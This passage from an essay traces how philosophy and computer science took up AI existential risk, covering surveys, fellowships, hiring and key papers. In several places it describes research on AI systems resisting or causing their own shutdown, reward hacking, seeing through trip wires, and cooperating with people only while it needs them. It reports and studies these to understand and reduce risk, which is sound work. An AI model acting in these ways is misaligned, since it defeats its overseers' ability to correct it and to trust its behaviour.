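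Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon raised a more technical objection in the journal *Ratio*. They argued that the case uses "intelligence" in two senses. The claim that machines will surpass people at everything relies on general intelligence, which in humans includes reflecting on one's goals and sometimes revising them. Orthogonality holds only if intelligence means just skill at finding means to fixed ends. A defender of Bostrom can reply that this skill is enough to make a system dangerous if it covers science, strategy and persuasion. The remaining dispute is whether a system could have all of that skill without ever questioning its goals.

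In "Against the Singularity Hypothesis" (*Philosophical Studies*), David Thorstad disputes the growth that Chalmers and Bostrom assumed. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, that the slowest part of a process limits the whole, and that physics limits the hardware. He also argues that large increases in computing power have often brought much smaller increases in performance. His best evidence comes from economists who measured research on computer chips. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling at a fairly steady rate, but by the 2010s each doubling took about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

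That evidence is inconclusive because software that can do research can also be copied. If the supply of artificial researchers grows faster than the problems get harder, progress speeds up anyway. Thorstad first circulated the paper in 2022, when AI systems did little AI research, and its premises are easier to test now.

Thorstad wrote his paper at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, which donors worried about existential risk helped to fund, and a leading journal published it. Searle, Müller, Cannon and Thorstad all gave reasons that a defender of the case for AI risk could answer, whereas philosophers who neglected the subject left nothing to quote. The critics' papers count as evidence of uptake, since a discipline has taken up a question when its members argue about the answer. But their conclusions also offer a respectable reason why some colleagues who looked into the subject chose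 to work on something else.

### The 2023 philosophy fellowship

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, paid a group of philosophers to work on AI risk. Its *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* gives two purposes. The first was research, in which fellows were to find an unclear idea in the existing literature, analyse it, and publish something that could guide technical work and strategy. The second was field-building, the deliberate creation of a research community, by "promoting and incentivizing" such research among academic philosophers generally.

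Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000 that paid for the fellowship, a workshop on adversarial robustness, and prizes in safety competitions at the 2022 NeurIPS conference. The centre counted eighteen original papers from the fellows. Even if the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, that would be under $80,000 a paper, which is not extravagant for research that includes salaries. The fellows also obtained $50,000 for a workshop to bring philosophers and technical researchers together, and the centre held a separate workshop for legal scholars.

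The thirteen speakers included Shelly Kagan and L. A. Paul of Yale, Peter Railton of Michigan and Lara Buchak of Princeton, who were well known for their work in ethics, metaphysics and decision theory. The programme also included AI researchers such as Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. For younger philosophers worried about looking eccentric to a hiring committee, the presence of famous philosophers probably mattered as much as the lectures.

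Several of the papers turned claims from forums and from *Superintelligence* into problems that philosophers know how to work on. Elliott Thornley's "The Shutdown Problem: Three Theorems" considers an artificial agent whose builders want it to be useful without interfering with its shutdown button. Thornley proved that agents whose preferences satisfy a few innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the button being pressed, even when this sets back their other goals. An agent that cares about outcomes will usually find either running or being shut down better than the other, and will then have a reason to bring it about. Builders who want an indifferent agent must therefore give up one of the conditions, and decision theorists can argue about which one. Simon Goldstein co-wrote a paper that instead proposed giving a machine the final goal of being shut down, so that it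 would tend to stop itself if it escaped control.

Other fellows weakened the case for alarm. In a draft, "Instrumental Convergence?", J. Dmitri Gallow asked what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were picked at random. He found some of the tendencies that Bostrom had predicted, including a bias towards keeping its present desires and towards choices that leave more options open. He did not find others, such as a general bias towards acquiring resources, and concluded that the tendencies gave at best weak support to a prediction of catastrophe. Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini argued that agents built on language models reduce the risk, because people can read their plans in ordinary sentences. Writers on AI risk had often relied on the claim that there are theorems showing that an agent must maximise expected utility or else be open to exploitation. In another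 paper, Thornley denied that any such theorems exist. The fellows plainly took up the topic because of the funding, but the funding does not seem to have determined their conclusions.

Not all of the fellowship's eighteen papers concerned advanced AI risk. Jacqueline Harding's article in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* is about what it means for a language model to represent something, and another paper argues that language models cannot replace human participants in research. Counting all eighteen therefore slightly overstates philosophy's output on the risk of catastrophe.

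The most visible result was a special issue of *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety. Kirk-Giannini, a fellow, edited it with Dan Hendrycks, who directs the centre. The call for papers, with a deadline of November 1, 2023, was open to philosophers with no connection to the fellowship, and the issue probably accounts for many of the papers that Azmi and colleagues found in that journal. Papers in a special issue are weaker evidence of uptake than the same papers in ordinary issues would be. But because of the issue, a philosopher who wrote on the shutdown problem in 2024 could cite a leading journal and no longer had to begin by persuading a referee that the question made sense.

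A specialist journal, *Philosophy of AI*, followed, and it opened with a paper on extinction. "AI Survival Stories", by Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, begins with a simple argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Anyone who expects humanity to survive has to reject one of these two claims, and the paper describes four possible reasons for doing so. A scientific barrier may stop AI systems from becoming extremely powerful, or people may ban the research. If the systems do become that powerful, their goals may not lead them to destroy us, or people may be able to detect and disable the ones whose goals would.

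The estimated probability of doom is the product of the chances that each story fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. A reader who gives each of the four stories an even chance of coming true gets about 6%, and one who gives each a 10% chance gets about 66%. The method makes optimists say what they are relying on, but the answer depends on how they divide up the stories. Splitting one story into two and giving each an even chance lowers the 6% estimate to about 3%, without any change in the facts about AI.

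Goldstein had been a fellow at the centre, and he and Cappelen worked at the University of Hong Kong, where the AI & Humanity Lab planned a workshop on AI benchmarks for March 2024. With so few people involved, one fellowship could produce a journal's first article and much of the discussion around it. This arguably shows how narrow the field was, but it also shows how little was needed to start it.

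### Two closures at Oxford

Oxford closed the Future of Humanity Institute on April 16, 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "increasing administrative headwinds within the Faculty of Philosophy". It said the faculty had frozen the institute's fundraising and hiring in 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff's contracts. The university told reporters only that it regularly considers how best to organise its research, and that work in the area would probably continue elsewhere in Oxford.

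Anders Sandberg, who worked at the institute for most of its existence, wrote in a final report that getting one small grant into its account took 308 emails, after both the funder and the university had approved it. He also admitted that he and his colleagues had not put enough effort into university politics or their relationship with the faculty. Many news reports recalled a racist email that Bostrom had written in the 1990s and apologised for in January 2023, but the freeze had begun more than two years before the apology.

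None of these explanations is a judgement on the research, and treating the closure as one would be a mistake. The closure does show that a topic can have money, staff and fame without a secure place in its discipline. Donors had paid for most of the posts, so the faculty could let them lapse without giving up anything it had chosen to fund itself.

The Global Priorities Institute, which studied how to do the most good with limited resources, closed in July 2025 with much less public argument. It had been a good place for a young philosopher to get to know the field. *Writing about my job*, by a research fellow at the Future of Humanity Institute, describes one such route. The author hastily made a conference poster, partly for the money, and about a year later this apparently led to a place among the Global Priorities Institute's first summer fellows in 2018. The two institutes shared an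 office and a kitchen at the time, and meeting people there led to work at AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI. For years, philosophers entered the field through such acquaintances because no department was advertising for them.

### What the job advertisements show

Departments do advertise now, at least for philosophers who work on AI. In *AI in the philosophy job market* (2026), Charles Lassiter, a philosopher at Gonzaga University, studied advertisements from 2013 to 2026 on PhilJobs, the main job board for academic philosophy in the English-speaking world. He used the language model Claude Sonnet 4.6 to look for mentions of AI and related terms, such as machine learning, neural networks and robotics. The share of advertisements that mentioned them rose from roughly 1% in 2013 to 16% in 2025.

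Lassiter then corrected the results by removing 27 advertisements that had nothing to do with AI, including 15 from Wake Forest University, and adding 32 that the search had missed. From samples, he estimated that about 11% of the remaining AI advertisements did not belong (95% confidence interval 6% to 19%) and that the search had missed about 2% (1% to 4%). The 2% seems to be a share of the advertisements that the search did not select, because Lassiter equates it with 100 to 280 missing ones. He puts the overall uncertainty for any year at about 10% to 15%.

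That is reasonable for recent years, but the errors matter much more at the start of the period, when there were few AI advertisements. The table applies his two central estimates to its start and end.

| Year | Share the search found | Genuine ones among them | Genuine ones missed | Corrected share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 1% | 0.9% | 2.0% | 2.9% |
| 2025 | 16% | 14.2% | 1.7% | 15.9% |

On these figures, the share grew five- to sixfold rather than sixteenfold. The correction probably lowers the estimate too much. Many of the missed advertisements used phrases such as "trustworthy AI", which were rare in 2013, and Lassiter found that the spurious ones were concentrated in the early years. The share grew either way, but the starting point is too uncertain to say exactly by how much.

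The share peaked in 2020, then fell, and did not recover until 2023. Lassiter attributes the peak to the pandemic and to publicity for GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released that year. The pandemic seems the better explanation. The number of AI posts stayed about the same afterwards, while total posts rose in 2021 and 2022 as universities resumed hiring, which alone would lower the share.

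In *AI and the job market for philosophers* (2026), the blogger Nate Meyvis makes the same kind of point about the recent rise. He reads Lassiter's charts as showing that AI's share grew from 2023 to 2025 because there were fewer jobs overall, not because there were more AI jobs. To use invented numbers, fifty AI posts make up 10% of 500 jobs but 16% of 310.

The objection looks sound for those two years, but it cannot explain the whole period. If the number of AI posts had stayed at its 2013 level, the total number of posts would have had to fall by about 94% to raise AI's share from 1% to 16%, or by more than 80% on the corrected figures. No fall of that size occurred. Even from 2023 to 2025, departments gave AI a larger share of a smaller number of posts, so relative demand for AI did grow, although a candidate would have found no more AI openings than before.

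Meyvis also objected that Lassiter did not explain exactly what the language model did and what simple keyword matching did, and that a person could have labelled by hand the couple of hundred advertisements so far in 2026. The partial data for 2026 have attracted the most attention. Leiter Reports' *The demand for philosophy of AI in job ads is as huge* (2026) cited Lassiter's analysis as showing that more than 20% of advertisements now mention AI. Brian Leiter, who runs that blog, predicted many weak appointments because few philosophers have real expertise. Meyvis answered that almost nobody in any field has long experience of generative AI, and that philosophers have often been useful when everyone was ignorant.

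By October, more than a dozen American departments, including those at Purdue and Georgia Tech, had announced tenure-track searches focused on AI, Palmer (2026) reported in *Universities Are on an AI Philosopher Hiring Spree*. Part of the reason is money. Joshua Thurow, who chairs the department at the University of Texas at San Antonio, told Palmer that many departments struggle to get any hire approved, and that "AI is the thing that every university is excited about right now". His own department had just made its first tenure-track hire in years. Cameron Buckner, who holds a chair in the philosophy of AI at Florida, described a "great hunger" among undergraduates to understand what is happening. According to an earlier Daily Nous post, *The Demand for "AI & Philosophy" Hires & Expertise*, administrators wanted enrolments and research money.

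This process differs from the one that produced the fellowship, because a donor who worries about extinction pays for work on extinction, while a dean who wants students to enrol will be satisfied with a popular course on AI. LSE's *Open Position* (2025), an advertisement for an assistant professor of philosophy "with focus on AI", shows how broad such a post can be. It required research with a substantial connection to AI and gave as examples philosophy of science, logic, moral and political philosophy, and philosophy of law. Someone who studies machine-generated proofs or biased sentencing software could get the job, and would count towards Lassiter's 16%, without having any view on whether AI could destroy humanity.

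Lassiter sorted the advertisements by fields such as ethics, mind and logic, and by their overlap with the philosophy of technology (about 14%), but not by whether they concerned risk. His figures therefore give only an upper limit on the demand for philosophers of advanced AI risk, and the actual demand could be a small fraction of that. The hiring boom may even overstate the interest in AI itself. One reader, commenting on Lassiter's guest post at Daily Nous, advised candidates to "throw a bone" to AI in a few publications and return to their real interests once hired. Justin Weinberg, the site's editor, wrote in his introduction to the post that much of the hiring is "catch-up", as the philosophy of AI comes level with other applied fields such as bioethics.

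More of the AI jobs in philosophy are now permanent. Lassiter found that 2016 was the last complete year in which fixed-term positions made up a larger share of AI job advertisements than tenure-track ones. Philosophers who want to work on AI risk can now apply for jobs without hiding that interest, which few could do when Chalmers wrote.

### Philosophers in AI companies

AI companies also hire philosophers, and these jobs are often more closely connected to risk. Daily Nous' *Philosophers Working in or with AI Firms & Organizations* (2026) names Amanda Askell, Joe Carlsmith, Ben Levinstein and Jackson Kernion at Anthropic, and Iason Gabriel, Adam Bales, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, Arianna Manzini and Julia Haas at Google DeepMind. In July it added Harvey Lederman, on leave from the University of Texas, who was joining Anthropic to work on "alignment and character". Since 2021, Askell has helped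 shape the character of Claude, Anthropic's language model.

Enthusiasts make the movement of philosophers into technology companies sound very large. Buckner told Palmer that big technology companies had already hired half of his friends in the field. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in June 2026 that the company had just hired "a whole bunch" of philosophers, according to the University of York's *Tech boss recommends studying philosophy in the Age of AI* (2026). The economist Tyler Cowen opened a July talk at Google DeepMind, *Human Life in a Post-AGI World* (2026), by saying that he had never spoken to so many philosophers there.

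Nobody has given a total for the philosophers AI companies have hired. In Leiter Reports' *Why AI companies are hiring philosophers* (2026), Leiter asked for figures and dismissed as nonsense the philosopher Luciano Floridi's claim that departments were "haemorrhaging" staff. There are far more new doctorates in philosophy than academic jobs, so a handful of departures would hardly leave departments short of staff. The main text of the Daily Nous list names ten people at the two companies. Readers added more in the comments, but some of those work in law, policy or chip design, and the list was not meant to be complete.

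Daily Nous also published *The Philosophy Job Market Deepfake*, a sceptical guest post by Aaron Kagan, who has a doctorate in philosophy and cognitive science and has worked at Google and Meta. The post was introduced with the words "AI companies are hiring philosophers! Sort of." The site described the reality as more complicated and less clear than mainstream articles had suggested when they said AI had opened a new career path for people with philosophy degrees.

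Some of the confusion is about what counts as a job. Handshake's advertisement *Philosophy Expert* offers people with philosophy doctorates hourly contract work evaluating AI-generated text, usually for 5 to 20 hours a week. Samuel Elgin, a philosopher who does similar consulting, wrote in the comments on the Daily Nous list that he gives a program a moral dilemma, presses it on the weak points of its answer and writes up the result. This is paid philosophical work, and some of it may make models reason better. But a newspaper that counts it together with Askell's position will greatly exaggerate how many philosophers have careers in AI companies.

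Critics worry more about what the companies gain from hiring philosophers. The Week's *Why AI firms are turning to philosophers* reports a fear of "ethics-washing", in which a company hires serious thinkers partly to look committed to safety. A subtler problem for the discipline is that when a philosopher at an AI company publishes an article on whether AI is dangerous, the employer has a financial interest in the answer, and the reader may not know this.

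*Philosophy's Alignment Problem* discusses an open letter that asks philosophy journals to make authors disclose ties to the AI industry, as some journals already do. More than 150 people signed the letter within days. Medical journals have had such rules for decades because drug companies pay for much of the research they print. Philosophy had rarely needed them because hardly anyone stood to make money from a philosophical argument.

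## Computer science and AI risk

AI researchers held an official inquiry into the long-term dangers of their work before Chalmers published his paper on the singularity. In 2008 Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, and he convened a panel of leading researchers to consider where AI was heading. AAAI said that anxieties among scientists and the public had made the subject worth more thought, and it asked the panel to address the "myths and potential realities" of those anxieties.

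Horvitz and Selman (2009), who chaired the panel, reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion and large-scale loss of control. They associated such fears with science fiction and futurists. One subgroup suggested explaining to the public why scientists felt comfortable, but it also saw value in better methods for checking what complex systems might do. Some members wanted a clearer definition of "intelligence explosion" so that technical work could show how likely one was.

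The panel met in February 2009 at Asilomar, the Californian conference centre where molecular biologists had debated the hazards of genetic engineering in 1975. Horvitz and Selman liked the association with responsible science but said the two meetings were otherwise not alike. The biologists had met after sudden advances, during a moratorium on some of their own experiments, whereas AI researchers openly called their progress somewhat disappointing. The panel was reassured partly by this slow progress, so faster progress would give its members reason to reconsider.

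### Signatures from respected researchers

The field sped up from 2012. As Burden et al. recount, better hardware let researchers scale up neural networks, which reached human-level play in most Atari games and beat a world champion at Go. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor and co-author of the standard AI textbook, began to speak publicly in 2013 about losing control of such systems. In April 2014, he and the physicists Stephen Hawking and Max Tegmark published an article on the danger.

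David Krueger, the Montreal professor, was entering machine learning at about this time. By his account, colleagues dismissed Russell as a relic of the older approaches that neural networks were replacing. He remembers the three best-known pioneers of deep learning, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, playing down the danger, though Bengio soon softened. When Krueger told strangers at conferences that he worked on stopping AI from killing everyone, they would say something friendly and describe their own work on computer vision. He felt they were treating him like a cult member. This is one frustrated person's memory, and some of the strangers may just have wanted to discuss their work. But people seldom record such reactions, and his account is similar to Saphra's comparison of alignment researchers with religious recruiters.

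In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit co-founded by Tegmark, held a conference in Puerto Rico that brought together AI researchers and people worried about superintelligence. The institute also published an open letter, with a research agenda attached, calling for research on making AI robust and beneficial. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reports that 8,600 people signed the letter. Horvitz and Selman were among them. A grants programme followed.

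The letter mentioned avoiding "potential pitfalls" but not extinction. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could comfortably sign it, so the signatures are weak evidence of what the signers believed. They still helped young researchers, who could now point to signers who led the field's societies when a supervisor asked whether the subject was serious.

Horvitz meanwhile helped to make the AAAI inquiry permanent. The One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a Stanford project that plans to issue reports for a century, grew out of the AAAI panel (Horvitz, 2014, *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence*). Its first report, published in 2016, considered how AI might change a typical North American city by 2030. The study panel found no cause for concern that AI was an imminent threat to humankind, and wrote mostly about topics such as transport,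 health care and employment. The report showed what the field's senior members considered worth covering at length, but it did little to rebut Bostrom or Russell, who had not said that the threat was imminent.

### From superintelligence to a cleaning robot

Doctoral students who fully agreed with the open letter still needed research topics they could turn into conference papers. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, posted in June 2016, supplied some. Three of its six authors worked at Google Brain, one at OpenAI, one at Stanford and one at Berkeley.

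"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind and the system built for it produces harmful and unexpected results. The definition doesn't depend on how intelligent the system is, so it covers both Bostrom's hypothetical superintelligence that makes paperclips and a robot that breaks a vase.

Next they sorted accidents by what had gone wrong in the design. The designer may have given the system the wrong objective. The objective may be right but too difficult to check often, so the system has to infer what people want from a few examples. Or the objective may be right but the learning process may cause harm, because the system tries something dangerous or meets conditions its training did not cover. From these categories they derived five research problems, illustrated them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot, and proposed experiments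 for each.

| Problem | What the robot might do | A proposed experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Have an agent move a block past randomly placed vases, without telling it to avoid them |
| Reward hacking | Close its eyes so that it sees no mess | Let an agent distort its own perceptions, and see whether it still pursues the real goal |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away someone's phone, because people can check only a few of its decisions | Show the agent its reward in a random 10% of episodes, and measure how fast it learns |
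| Safe exploration | Try putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet | Build toy environments with varied disasters that a careful agent could foresee |
| Distributional shift | Use factory-strength chemicals in an office | Test whether a speech recogniser knows when it is likely to mishear noisy or accented speech |

A reinforcement learning agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. Suppose an agent working in an office gets 10 points for delivering a box and loses 0.1 for every step. The direct route takes 8 steps and breaks a vase, and earns 9.2 points. The route around the vase takes 12 steps and earns 8.8, so the agent breaks the vase. Its designers could subtract points for broken vases, but an office contains far too many other things to list.

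Amodei and colleagues therefore considered penalising change in general. The agent would maximise its task reward minus λ × d(s, s₀), where d measures how far the room's present state s is from its initial state s₀, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty for moving the box is the same on either route. If breaking the vase adds one point to the penalty, the direct route now earns only 8.2 and the agent goes round.

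"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" discusses penalising an agent for changing its environment. An agent penalised for every departure from the initial state will also resist changes that other people make. A better penalty might compare the environment with how it would have looked if the agent had done nothing. But "doing nothing" is hard to define for a robot that is already carrying something heavy, since stopping suddenly could be the most destructive choice. The paper also suggests penalising the agent's "empowerment", a measure of how precisely its actions can control its surroundings, but this measure can miss large effects. A button that cuts off the power to a million homes gives the agent just one bit of empowerment, because the agent can only press it or not.

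Each of these flaws could lead to another paper of a kind that suited conference review. Reviewers with several submissions to read in a few weeks want to know whether the problem is clear, whether the new method does better than an existing one, and whether someone else could repeat the experiment. They can judge all of this without an opinion about superintelligence. The work could also gain credibility from its ties to existing subfields, since safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures. *Concrete Problems* itself was a preprint that proposed experiments and reported no results of its own.

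In "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Amodei and colleagues distanced themselves from talk of extreme scenarios, which they wrote could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision". They credited a "futurist community", in which they included the Future of Humanity Institute and MIRI, with studying some of the same problems at "a more philosophical level". This resembles Gieryn's boundary-work, except that they drew a boundary to bring a topic into computer science. Critics with a low opinion of futurists could still accept a paper on reward hacking.

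The approach spread. In *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), researchers at DeepMind turned several of the problems into small computer games and ran two standard learning algorithms on them. Both algorithms learned to collect the visible reward quite well, but failed the games in which that reward didn't match what the designers wanted. The researchers had expected this, because neither algorithm had any mechanism for dealing with such a mismatch. Anyone with a new idea could now try to improve on those results. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), a guide to the field, called *Concrete Problems* a landmark.

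But a good result in a small game may reveal little about advanced AI. *Concrete Problems* suggested planting a deliberate weakness as a "trip wire" and stopping any agent that exploited it. Amodei and colleagues warned that a sufficiently capable agent might see through the trap and misbehave in some less obvious way, which nobody could study with the simple agents of 2016. Krueger and Andrew Critch addressed advanced AI more directly in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), which considers how AI could lead to human extinction and how technical research might reduce the risk. Reviewers of such work have to judge the scenarios as well as the methods.

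### What researchers say when someone asks them

Published papers show what researchers work on, but not what they believe about AI risk, so several groups have used surveys to try to find out. Vincent Müller, who later criticized the case for AI risk in *Ratio*, ran an early survey with Bostrom because some people were worried about superintelligence while others considered it science fiction. The median respondent gave machines an even chance of reaching a high level of intelligence by 2040 to 2050 (Müller and Bostrom 2016, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*).

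Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts have run the longest series of surveys, which they send to people who have published at leading machine learning venues. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the most recent published round, with answers from October 2023. All three rounds asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and how good or bad the long-run result would be for humanity.

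| Round | Authors contacted | Responses | Response rate | Even chance of machines doing every task | Median chance of an "extremely bad" result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Two conferences | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% |
| 2022 | Two conferences | 738 | about 17% | 2060 | 5% |
| 2023 | Five conferences and a journal | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% |

The date by which researchers expected powerful AI hardly changed over six years, then moved thirteen years earlier between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared. But they did not become more pessimistic about its consequences. Their median estimate of the chance of a result as bad as human extinction stayed at 5%, and the mean fell from 14% to 9%.

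The dates deserve little trust, because they depend heavily on how the questions were worded. When Grace and colleagues asked about the automation of all occupations rather than all tasks, the answer was 2116 instead of 2047. The forecast for machines that can do every task was 17 years when respondents had to name a year for a given probability, and 34 years when they had to name a probability for a given year. But the wording stayed nearly the same from round to round, so the shift between 2022 and 2023 is better evidence than either date.

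The 2023 round also asked directly about human extinction "or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". Each respondent saw one of three versions.

| Version of the question | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| People's inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

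Losing control is only one way in which AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than one from any AI-related cause. Yet respondents who saw the narrower question gave higher answers, and the gap between the means is about 2.7 standard errors, which is probably too large to be chance. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine. Grace and colleagues cite a more extreme case from a related study, in which college graduates' estimates differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on whether the question included examples of rare events. The 5% shows that many researchers would not rule out a catastrophe, but it doesn't measure the risk.

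After reading a summary of Russell's argument that advanced AI gives people what they ask for rather than what they want, 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. About 70% wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, but respondents did not generally think that working on alignment was more valuable than working on other problems in AI.

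### The argument over who answers

Critics objected to the survey's questions and to its sample. Thomas Dietterich, a former AAAI president who had served on Horvitz's panel, was invited to take part but declined after reading the questions. In *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some made respondents assume that machines would one day outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, of the University of Amsterdam, regretted taking part because the questions about extinction did not say how it would happen. Others pointed out that AI Impacts had received money from funders associated with effective altruism, a movement whose donors paid for much of the early work on AI risk.

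In 2023, 57.8% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. Only 15% of the researchers whom the invitations reached responded, so those who gave this answer made up only about 8% of the researchers reached. Any claim about the other 85% assumes that they think much as the respondents do.

Grace (2025) replied at length in *FAQ*, a post that AI Impacts published on October 31, 2025. Grace pointed out that the invitation offered $50 and mentioned only the future of AI progress, so most people had no reason to expect questions about extinction. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impact of smarter-than-human machines. Those who had thought about it little or very little still gave a median 5% chance of extinction or similar disempowerment.

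That last figure is Grace's best evidence that enthusiasts did not produce the result. It does not address the opposite worry, that people like Dietterich decline to respond. An informal poll of twelve people suggested to Grace that such objections might account for about 10% of non-respondents, though she thought even that unlikely. If the 10% is right, all of them would have answered zero, and the other non-respondents resemble the respondents, then the share giving at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome would fall from 57.8% to about 53%, and the median would stay at 5%. The median would drop below 5% only if determined sceptics made up more than about 16% of non-respondents, which is quite possible given how small Grace's poll was.

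*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), by a separate team, reported a lower figure. In its 2019 survey of 296 researchers from the two conferences that Grace had used in 2016, the median chance of an extremely bad outcome was 2%. It is also unclear how much weight to give the least informed respondents. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) found that experts who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Reading the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may read more of them.

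In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) reported the largest rival survey. They wrote to 99,516 authors of AI preprints in the summer of 2024 and analysed 4,260 responses. They argued that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future and hides how uncertain they are. Their own questions included "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk, compared with 10.6% for malicious use and 8.8% for misinformation.

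The 3% figure depends on how the team sorted the answers. The team counted "alignment and control" (4.0%), "advanced AI" (2.0%), unspecified "safety" (1.6%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) as separate categories. One answer under "safety" was that artificial general intelligence is approaching and we are not ready. Together with the 3%, these four categories come to about 12%, or somewhat less if some answers fell into more than one category. That total is larger than any single category in the list.

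This result also does not contradict Grace's. A person can think that AI has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and still worry most about fake news, which is already here. Grace and colleagues' respondents ranked false information first among eleven dangers, with 86% calling it a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues also had a weaker sample. Their reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the survey, but the answers they analysed came from about 4% of the people they invited.

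Grace ran another round in 2024 and wrote in October 2025 that its results were coming soon. They will come from a new set of volunteers, so a change in the median could reflect a change in who replied. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a newer panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, that surveys the same experts repeatedly. This should make it easier to tell when they have changed their minds.

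### The 2023 statement and its critics

On May 30, 2023, the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement calling on the world to treat the danger of extinction from AI as "a global priority", along with dangers like pandemics and nuclear war. The organisers of the open letter eight years earlier had avoided the word "extinction". Hinton and Bengio, two of the three pioneers whom Krueger remembered as dismissive, signed the new statement, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. LeCun did not. The statement gave no probability and no mechanism, so someone who put the risk at 1% could sign it alongside someone who put it at 50%.

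Researchers had been arguing against such claims for years. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, had collected their objections in a 2021 survey called "AI Risk Skepticism". The survey is a useful record of the debate before ChatGPT, but Yampolskiy was not neutral, since he also suggested ways to make AI researchers less sceptical.

*The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 essay by Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues in the magazine Noema, was one of the fullest replies to the statement. Three of its four authors belonged to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio had founded, and the fourth was a vice president at Google. They accepted that AI could help kill millions of people, for instance if a government connected a flawed system to nuclear weapons, but they denied that a superintelligence acting on its own was likely to wipe out humanity.

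Their main argument came from biology. One species destroys another by competing for resources, hunting or changing the environment, they wrote, and greater intelligence does not decide the outcome. Early plants probably helped kill off many cleverer species by changing the atmosphere. AI systems depend on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so a superintelligence would have good reason to keep people alive, they argued. It could do without them only if machines ran every mine, power station and chip factory. Reaching that point would take a long time and give people many "checkpoints" at which to intervene.

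This argument is sensible for the near future, but it weakens as automation advances. Companies would automate mines and factories one at a time to save money, and each step would look like ordinary business. A checkpoint is useful only if somebody is watching for danger and can stop the process. A system that could plan ahead would also have reason to cooperate while it needed people, so its good behaviour then would be weak evidence of what it would do later.

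Richards and colleagues also compared worry about extinction to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite punishment outweighs everything else, however unlikely it is. That is a fair objection to anyone who relies on infinite stakes and a tiny probability. But worry about extinction doesn't require infinite stakes, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million lives. Whether the comparison is right depends on the probability of extinction, which the two sides dispute.

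Richards and colleagues' weakest argument was that most AI researchers must at some level consider extinction a remote possibility, because they carry on with their work and do not want governments to control it like nuclear technology. But a majority of the active researchers in Grace's survey gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. And people can carry on with work they consider dangerous because they expect large benefits or think someone else would do it anyway.

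The essay called some research on existential risk worthwhile but objected to making it a global priority, mainly because governments and academics have limited attention. By 2023, these critics were arguing about how much of this research the field needed, whereas Horvitz's panel had asked whether the idea made sense at all.

### Conferences, posts and companies

Safety has since become a routine subject at the big conferences. Under the narrow count described earlier, its share of accepted papers at three of them had reached 8.3% by 2026. Stanford's AI Index, an annual collection of statistics, uses the broader category of "responsible AI", which also covers privacy and fairness. Its 2025 edition counted 1,278 such papers at leading conferences in 2024, up from 992 the year before.

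Conference organisers have also created categories for these papers. AAAI's conference in January 2026 had a special track on AI alignment. ICLR, another of the largest machine learning conferences, has listed "alignment, fairness, safety, privacy, and societal considerations" as a subject area for submissions. A subject area like this suggests that the organisers expect such papers every year and need reviewers who can judge them, but it doesn't show how many of the papers concern advanced AI. In machine learning, "alignment" often means training a chatbot to follow instructions and give answers people like, which companies would want even if they weren't worried about AI risk.

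Researchers can also attend more specialised meetings. A conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning began in 2023. The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, whose president is Russell, held its first conference in Paris in February 2025.

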